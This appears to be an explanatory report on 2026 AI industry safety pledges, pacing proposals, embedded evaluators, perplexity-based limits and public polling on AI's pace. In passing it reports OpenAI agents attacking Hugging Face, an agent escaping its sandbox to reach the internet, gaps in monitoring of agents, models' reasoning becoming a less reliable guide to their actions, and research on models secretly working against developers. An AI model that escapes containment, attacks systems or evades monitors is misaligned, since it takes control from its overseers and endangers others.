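| **Anthropic, October 2024** | If a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
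| **OpenAI, April 2025** | If a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Unless Anthropic was ahead and the risk of catastrophe was significant |

Anthropic added an exception to its safety promises for when rivals are careless, and OpenAI did the same six months later. If competition spreads good practices between companies, as Amodei says, it may also spread exceptions to those practices.

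The 2026 change was a public revision to a policy that had always allowed amendments, but it did much of the damage of a broken promise. Toner and her co-authors had argued that a commitment is believable when the company would lose something by breaking it. A pledge to pause requires no sacrifice until a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge when it thought that might soon happen. Other companies and governments now have less reason to rely on such pledges, even sincere ones.

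Kaplan could have made the same argument in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and a company that stopped alone would predictably have fallen behind. Either the founders expected other companies or governments to follow their example, or they had not thought hard enough about what keeping the pledge would mean. The new policy still allows a pause, and Anthropic did delay a training run later in 2026, but its leaders were free not to.

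### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and published results showing that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most common tests. Some people who followed the company were angry because they had understood that it would match the most capable models but not surpass them. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said he had got the same impression from Amodei.

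Anthropic had encouraged this belief. In its 2023 essay on safety, it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and gave the delayed release of the first Claude as an example. But the essay contained no promise to stay behind. A month later, TechCrunch reported on a document for investors in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than any that existed then. Anthropic also predicted in the document that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch.

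Anthropic therefore broke no public promise when it released Claude 3. Whether Amodei broke a private one depends on conversations that nobody recorded. GPT-4 was a year old by then, so overtaking it moved the frontier only a little. Still, a company benefits when it lets safety supporters expect restraint while promising investors dominance, and Anthropic could have corrected the supporters' belief at any time.

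### Late safety reports at Google DeepMind and xAI

Some of the clearest promises were to publish safety information, not to pause. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others agreed with the White House to publish reports, including safety test results, on all significant new models. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and xAI, promised that by the next international AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, they would publish plans for managing severe risks.

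Google DeepMind published its plan on time. But in March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, without a safety report. A short report followed about three weeks later, and a fuller one after that. Google said the March release was experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. Sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

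Google's distinction is weak because the public could already use the "experimental" model. A safety report is most useful before release, when outsiders can still object. But the White House agreement did not set a deadline for each report, so Google violated the purpose of its promise more clearly than the wording.

xAI published only a draft by the Paris summit. The draft applied to future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI said it would complete a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May 2025 without explaining why and published the finished policy in August. In the meantime it released Grok 4, at first without a safety report. This was a broken promise by any standard, and the company had set the deadline itself. Musk, who founded xAI, had signed the 2023 pause letter.

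### The firings of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI so that safety can catch up.

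ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement saying an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI gave no details.

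The researchers each described a different reason for being fired. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said a manager told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he was suspected of leaking company secrets, which he denied doing. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email.

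Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller defence in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees. They wrote that nobody had run an investigation like the Hugging Face one before, so OpenAI was making up its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, they wrote, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. They also denied leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's Astra model.

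The researchers agree with OpenAI that they shared material with outsiders and that Wang opened an email not meant for her. But they dispute whether any of this broke the rules at the time, and whether it was the real reason for the firings. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against employees whose work it finds inconvenient.

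OpenAI has not published the evidence that outsiders would need to settle this. METR declined to comment. OpenAI left its staff to decide whom to believe, as the directors had when they dismissed Altman in 2023.

OpenAI had never promised not to fire safety researchers, so the dismissals alone did not break a promise. The researchers were more worried that the dismissals might lead other staff to stop raising concerns or talking to outside experts if they could not tell what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules. A research leader at the company replied in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

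### Employee-like access

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to give outside evaluators less access. On September 12, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. There was some precedent for such access. In an exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies let METR study their most capable internal models and read the models' full chains of thought.

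The need for such access became clearer on October 22, when METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026).

On November 16 OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations would take part: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo would have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

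This is more access than most industries give critics, but less than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who has noticed a problem that managers want kept quiet is unlikely to raise it under those rules.

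OpenAI can also remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

OpenAI answered that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He added that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a voluntary agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

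Altman made his promise two months before OpenAI announced the pilot, so it is too early to say he has broken it. Whether he keeps it will depend mostly on whether evaluators can speak to employees without the company's permission.

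## Why did company leaders call for slower development in 2026, and how was that judged?

On September 12, 2026, Altman publicly agreed that AI development should slow down and promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." He was answering Amodei, who had proposed both that morning. Employees of several AI companies had already asked for a way to slow the whole field.

### The staff letter and the August pause

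In July, staff at the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

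The CBS News headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* overstates this request. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time", and someone could sign without thinking it was time to use that option. Amodei signed. Altman, who was meeting officials in Washington that week, also said he supported pacing. One signatory warned in a published comment that the idea "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse.

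On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. Kahn reports that the company paused training on its latest models in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

On Sunday, September 6, OpenAI published two posts that seemed to conflict. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. In the other post, which gave the figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also reported "strong progress" towards building, by March 2028, an automated researcher that would choose its own questions and need less supervision. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and the top tenth were using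 more than $7,000.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted a slowdown because the automation was working, so the posts conflict less than they seem to. But OpenAI presented its 2028 target as on course the same day he asked for restraint.

### Amodei's first essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. In 2023 he had considered a pause pointless, but he now gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he thought a more capable swarm could repeat on a catastrophic scale.

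He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
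2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it was "legally challenging".
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Amodei said pacing meant that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He said it did not mean halting training or technical progress.

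Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by that night. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies compete for, so he had an obvious interest in their continuing to hurry. Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter, agreed with Huang, but thought the weekend was the first time the industry had tried to slow down voluntarily. A board or the US government had imposed earlier interruptions, such as Altman's dismissal and a twenty-day government withdrawal of Anthropic's best models that June.

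However, the leaders gave up little by agreeing. By the standard of Toner's paper on costly signals, an executive who endorses a slowdown and then changes nothing has given little evidence of intending to slow down.

President Trump dismissed the danger of AI, but his administration still adopted some precautions. On September 14, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Fifteen days later, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies. Amodei says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

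On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that they accused the companies' leaders of making an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competition law exists partly to prevent the harm customers may suffer when rivals agree to hold back better products. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

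The suit exposed a weakness in voluntary pacing. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. A legal requirement would avoid both problems, because it would bind every company without any private deal between them.

### OpenAI stops for eleven days

On September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. An AI agent had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed on October 1. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

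This was much stronger evidence of willingness to slow down than a statement of support, because OpenAI gave up days of work on its best models while its rivals continued. But a company that cannot keep an agent inside its test environment has a reason to stop testing it, whatever the company thinks about how fast the industry should move.

By early October, people in the field were discussing whether to limit how intelligent a model could be, as well as how fast it got there. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, described this as a new part of the debate at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for company executives, nonprofit leaders and officials. He found the mood notably more urgent than in earlier years and attributed this partly to the Hugging Face attack. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

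Altman took up that idea in a November 18 interview with the *New York Times*, saying that control of the future could pass to AI by accident or by design. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he and Brockman agreed that handing over control would be a "terrible idea", though they differed on the risks and safeguards. Twelve days after the interview, they published a joint proposal, and Amodei published his second essay the same day.

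### What Amodei wants Congress to do

Amodei's second essay outlines a proposed federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, and the government could block public releases and internal uses that posed an unacceptable risk.

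A law about releases alone could leave recursive self-improvement untouched.

Amodei's speed limit would require a company that finished a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants to allow the ordinary help that AI already gives engineers, such as writing code to filter data, while preventing models from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

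His last principle would bar companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improved to match. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to set stronger rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. A company that wanted federal law to protect it from state rules and lawsuits would probably have asked for the opposite.

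Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists several changes:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, from theft.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving later ones.
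- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. He called the 14-day wait an experiment that might grow longer.

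### What Altman and Brockman want

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives. For that reason, they call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, but also want to limit how far it surpasses people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and want every frontier company to make the same commitment.

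They propose that companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. They also propose that a company be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

In the two proposals from November 30, Amodei mainly wants to control how quickly each generation of AI can help build the next, while Altman and Brockman want to control how far the whole process can go at a given time.

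| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| **Main limit** | A wait before a new model can help improve later ones | How capable AI may become relative to people |
| **First figure** | 60 to 90 days | None |
| **Measure of progress** | "Significantly greater capabilities", without a definition | Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text |
| **Who enforces it** | Government agencies, helped by licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Nobody named |
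| **Penalty for breaking it** | The government could block training or use | None named |

Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the OpenAI post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since a requirement to prove that safeguards work would be a real constraint if a strict outsider judged the proof. But Altman and Brockman do not say who would judge it. A company that sets its own threshold, judges its own proof and can later raise the limit is barely constrained.

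They do suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki warned in September that the reasoning of OpenAI's models was becoming a less reliable guide to what they do, so OpenAI may already be close to that threshold.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI's proposed measure comes from the way developers train language models. A model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it did not see in training.

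If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If it gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. A lower number means better prediction. For a text of n tokens, where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the correct ones, the formula is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

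Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to that number. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which they also call cross-entropy loss.

OpenAI published scores for its models on November 22, measured on the company's internal source code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI uses the natural logarithm, as is normal, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, so GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among fewer than three equally likely tokens.

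In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) explains why such a narrow test might measure something about intelligence in general. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. A program needs one bit to store a token to which it gave a probability of one half, and two bits if the probability was one quarter. To compress a large and varied body of text, a model has to learn the patterns behind it, which include facts, grammar and reasoning. Pachocki argues that most other methods used in AI make use of the intelligence that comes from this training.

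Perplexity could supply the measure that the founders' 2023 idea of a yearly limit on capability lacked. Unlike a count of chips, it would also reflect better algorithms, which lower a model's perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point but was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Mowshowitz calls it a good candidate for one of several measures, and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

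It would still be hard to build a rule on it. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would need to report their scores per character or in some other common unit. They would also need a common test. Anthropic cannot measure its models on OpenAI's private code unless OpenAI shares it, and a public test might end up in the training data, which would make a model look better than it was. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could leave source code out of pretraining, so that its model scored badly on code but remained capable at other things.

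Perplexity also reflects only part of what makes a model dangerous. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and its work as an agent, and they can give it new tools without changing how well it predicts text. Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to human intelligence, but perplexity doesn't show how a model compares with people, so somebody would have to decide what score corresponds to a given level above human intelligence.

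The measure might be more useful for Amodei's proposal. His waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it through many small improvements. A rule could instead start a new wait whenever perplexity had fallen by a set amount since the last approved model, however many steps that took.

### How much time would the delays buy?

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low.

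The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff and agents can spend December looking for better methods to use in the next training run. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions may be right, since six weeks could erase a good part of Anthropic's commercial lead and still do little to postpone dangerous AI.

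The shorter 14-day wait could do more because it would apply again to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives. The table combines their results with Lifland's. All the figures are forecasts from closely related models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

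| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

These estimates assume that a company maintains the wait throughout takeoff. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

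Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. At the same rate, a full year would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, since a 14-day wait gains 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting and a 60-day wait gains only 2.1. By his own standard, Amodei's initial figure for the law is much too low, though he would let an agency increase it.

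Lifland supports mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and the government's power to block dangerous models, but he does not think thresholds with matching safeguards are the best way to slow development now. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over whether each model's safeguards are adequate. He would prefer to limit the compute that companies use for AI research. He also disagrees with Amodei about the ultimate goal. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an international agreement. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

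### Should a company that fears catastrophe stop on its own?

The mathematician Olle Häggström reacted more harshly. After Amodei's first essay, he compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and said that Amodei wanted to slow down to about 50 when he needed to stop the car. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) raised the speed he thought Amodei would slow to from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

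Häggström assumed that there would be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its AI, and that nothing would progress during each 14-day wait. That would give people 84 extra days (6 × 14). He meant this as a generous estimate. Gould and Bostock found less than half as much extra time, because research does progress during the wait.

Häggström's main complaint is that Amodei will not adopt the 60- to 90-day wait unless his competitors have to do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally. If Amodei really believes a longer wait is needed, waiting only 14 days looks hypocritical.

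Anthropic's defenders answer that things could get worse if only Anthropic stopped. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter supposed that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Under those assumptions, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping.

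This comparison assumes that Anthropic would win the race by continuing. If its chances of winning were even, continuing would give a 70% chance of a good outcome. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that a dramatic stop would persuade others to slow down. Suppose a general slowdown raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%. With even odds of winning the race, stopping alone would then be better if it had more than a 29% chance of causing that slowdown. If Anthropic were certain to win by continuing, the threshold would be 57%.

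Häggström belongs to a camp that calls its policy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have also criticised Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA*. Given the figures above, the practical question is how other companies and governments would respond to a sudden stop, and there is little evidence on this. Nobody followed when Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, but in September 2026 three rival chief executives endorsed a slowdown within a day. An actual stop by a leading company would be a much stronger signal than either event.

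### Was the restraint real?

Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was "safety-washing". The commenter suggested that Anthropic had perhaps just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Amodei's account does not rule this out, since outsiders do not know what Anthropic had planned for November. Someone replied to the commenter that a fake pause would be reckless, because an employee would probably expose it.

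Embedded evaluators who can read a company's internal plans and records could check whether it moved a training run and what it did with the chips instead. This is why Amodei put evaluators first in his original plan.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a later issue of his newsletter, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Shareholders might have thought the delay would cost Anthropic little, or hoped that a law would slow its rivals too. One morning's trading is weak evidence for either explanation, but it gives little sign that they saw the delay as a great sacrifice.

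The charge of hypocrisy is stronger against the industry as a whole. Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that AI was speeding up its research enough to pass its own warning threshold. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large gain in its Gemini models. In September, the heads of both companies had endorsed slowing down.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and says Amodei has to believe it, because only that belief justifies Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, but he and Amodei disagree about whether the same is true of AI far more capable than people.

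The proposal can look to China like a way to lock in American leadership, and Amodei gives some grounds for this suspicion. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while negotiating with it about safety. If both countries slowed down equally, the one behind would stay behind. A Chinese government that cared mostly about catching up would have little reason to accept, though one that feared losing control of AI might still prefer to stay behind if that made development safer.

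### When does waiting make AI safer?

A delay reduces overall danger only if it removes more risk later than it adds in the meantime. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a delay can do this even if a lab learns nothing while it waits, because extra compute later lets the lab move through the most dangerous stages faster.

Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose the current model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month. Later models have a 2% chance each month, and the lab would need ten months to get through this more dangerous stage. Without a pause, the total risk is about 18%. If a 12-month pause lets the lab finish the dangerous stage in six months, the total falls to about 12.5%.

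If the current model already has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the same pause raises the total risk to more than 21%, because the lab runs a dangerous system for a year to avoid running a worse one for four months. In this example, the pause helps only if the current model's risk is below about 0.7% a month.

This suggests pausing early, while the available models are still fairly safe, which conflicts with Altman's long-standing plan to go fast first and slow down near the end. He has two replies. A company can reduce the danger of a late pause by switching the risky model off, and OpenAI did stop training and testing its most capable models in September. Researchers may also learn more about alignment from a late pause, a benefit that the calculation leaves out. Like Gan's result, the calculation also assumes that hurrying through the later stages does not make each step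 more dangerous.

Anthropic's delay differs from the pause in the model, because Anthropic kept doing research and did not wait for a large increase in its compute. The case for the delay depends almost entirely on what its staff do with the extra six weeks. Moving more than 100 people to safety and security is therefore probably more important than when training starts.

### Did Altman change his mind?

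Altman can fairly say that he always intended to slow down at some point. In 2023 OpenAI reserved slower development for "critical junctures" and suggested limits on compute and capability. By September 2026, agents were doing much of OpenAI's research, which was surely such a juncture.

OpenAI never defined those critical junctures, so almost any date could have fitted the plan. Altman proposed no slowdown when he announced the start of takeoff in June 2025, though that seems to be the kind of juncture he had in mind in 2023.

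The order of events in 2026 also suggests that Altman was reacting more than following a plan. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and stopped again after an agent escaped. Altman endorsed a general slowdown on the day his main rival proposed one. The profit-seeking companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model would behave much the same way.

So Altman's position in 2026 was closer to his position of 2023 than to that of 2025, when he mostly stressed speed and competition with China. In September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. But his November proposal does not show whether he again wants governments to license powerful models. If a public agency judged whether a company could pass each threshold, the result would be close to the licensing he recommended in 2023, but leaving that judgment to the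 companies would mean he had kept his 2025 objection to government approval.

Altman's statements have never explained how society would set limits on AI. In May 2023, he and his co-founders wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but OpenAI admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they still did not say how society would decide.

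## What does the public think of the pace and of Altman?

When Altman and Brockman wrote in November 2026 that society must decide how far AI should surpass people, most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, about two weeks after company leaders called for slower development (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

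Such majorities date back to at least August 2023, when a new think tank, the AI Policy Institute, launched with a survey of voters. In that survey, 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. According to the institute's *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI*, 83% also believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* (2023) appears to describe the same survey, in which YouGov questioned 1,001 voters online between July 18 and 21, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The institute paid for the survey and campaigns for regulation, so it had an interest in finding high levels of concern.

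The Pew Research Center, which takes no side on AI policy and gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a charity, surveyed 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow, and 16% were not sure.

Between Pew's survey and the September poll, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown. The share of people who thought AI was developing too fast rose by one point, well within the margin of error. But the two polls offered different answers, so the small change doesn't show that the warnings changed nobody's mind. The three answers in the September poll account for 99% of respondents, so almost none could have been recorded as "not sure". Among respondents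 in Pew's survey who chose a side, 75% said "too quickly".

Other polls from that September do not settle the question. Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, roughly as Amodei had just proposed. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing concern in Britain during a week of public warnings.

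### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters got very different results in 2023 depending on what they asked. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected several of those surveys, including one by the polling company Public First. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* covers a separate 2023 survey on attitudes to AI. The table compares these surveys with the other polls on pace.

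| Poll | Too fast, or should slow down | About right, or keep the same pace | Too slow, or should speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Policy Institute, July 2023** | 72% | – | 8% |
| **AIMS survey, 2023** | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
| **Public First, 2023** | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| **Pew, February 2026** | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| **AP-NORC, September 2026** | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Public First offered "continue at around the same pace" as an answer, and it was the most popular choice. The AI Policy Institute asked about slowing down or speeding up, and more than twice as many people chose slowing down as in Public First's poll. But in every version of the question, at least three times as many people wanted AI to go slower as wanted it to go faster, and that result is much more reliable than any single percentage.

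The apparent trend also depends on the starting point. Americans seem to have become less worried if the latest 64% is compared with the AI Policy Institute's 72%, but much more worried if it is compared with the AIMS survey's 49%. The second comparison is better, at least up to Pew's survey, because the AIMS and Pew questions both asked whether AI was too fast and let people say they were unsure. But the two organisations recruited people differently.

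Gallup, working with Bentley University, avoids this problem by repeating the same question. According to its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. That share rose sharply in the past year, but only back to about where it was when ChatGPT was new. In 2026 a small majority, 52%, said AI did equal amounts of harm and good, though people who think so may still want AI development to slow down.

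The wording of some survey questions favors one answer. In a 2023 Ipsos survey listed by AI Impacts, 75% said "unchecked development of AI" was a bigger risk than government regulation slowing it down, and 21% said the opposite. The word "unchecked" suggests that AI development should be checked. When Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling group, showed people a message for slowing down and one against, 56% agreed with the first and 35% with the second. Some people were probably also guessing, since 6%, 10% and 22% in three surveys said that AI was already smarter than humans.

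The September 2026 poll suggests that far more people worry about losing control of AI than about losing a race with other countries, two dangers that politicians and company leaders often mention. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with countries like China.

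But the pollsters asked people to rate each goal separately, so nobody had to choose between them. Trump opposes a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, and Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. A poll could test those positions directly by asking whether the United States should slow down even if China overtook it, and fewer people might say yes. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher interviewed for the Ortutay and Sanders article, had considered that choice and did not see why Americans had to do something just because China was doing it.

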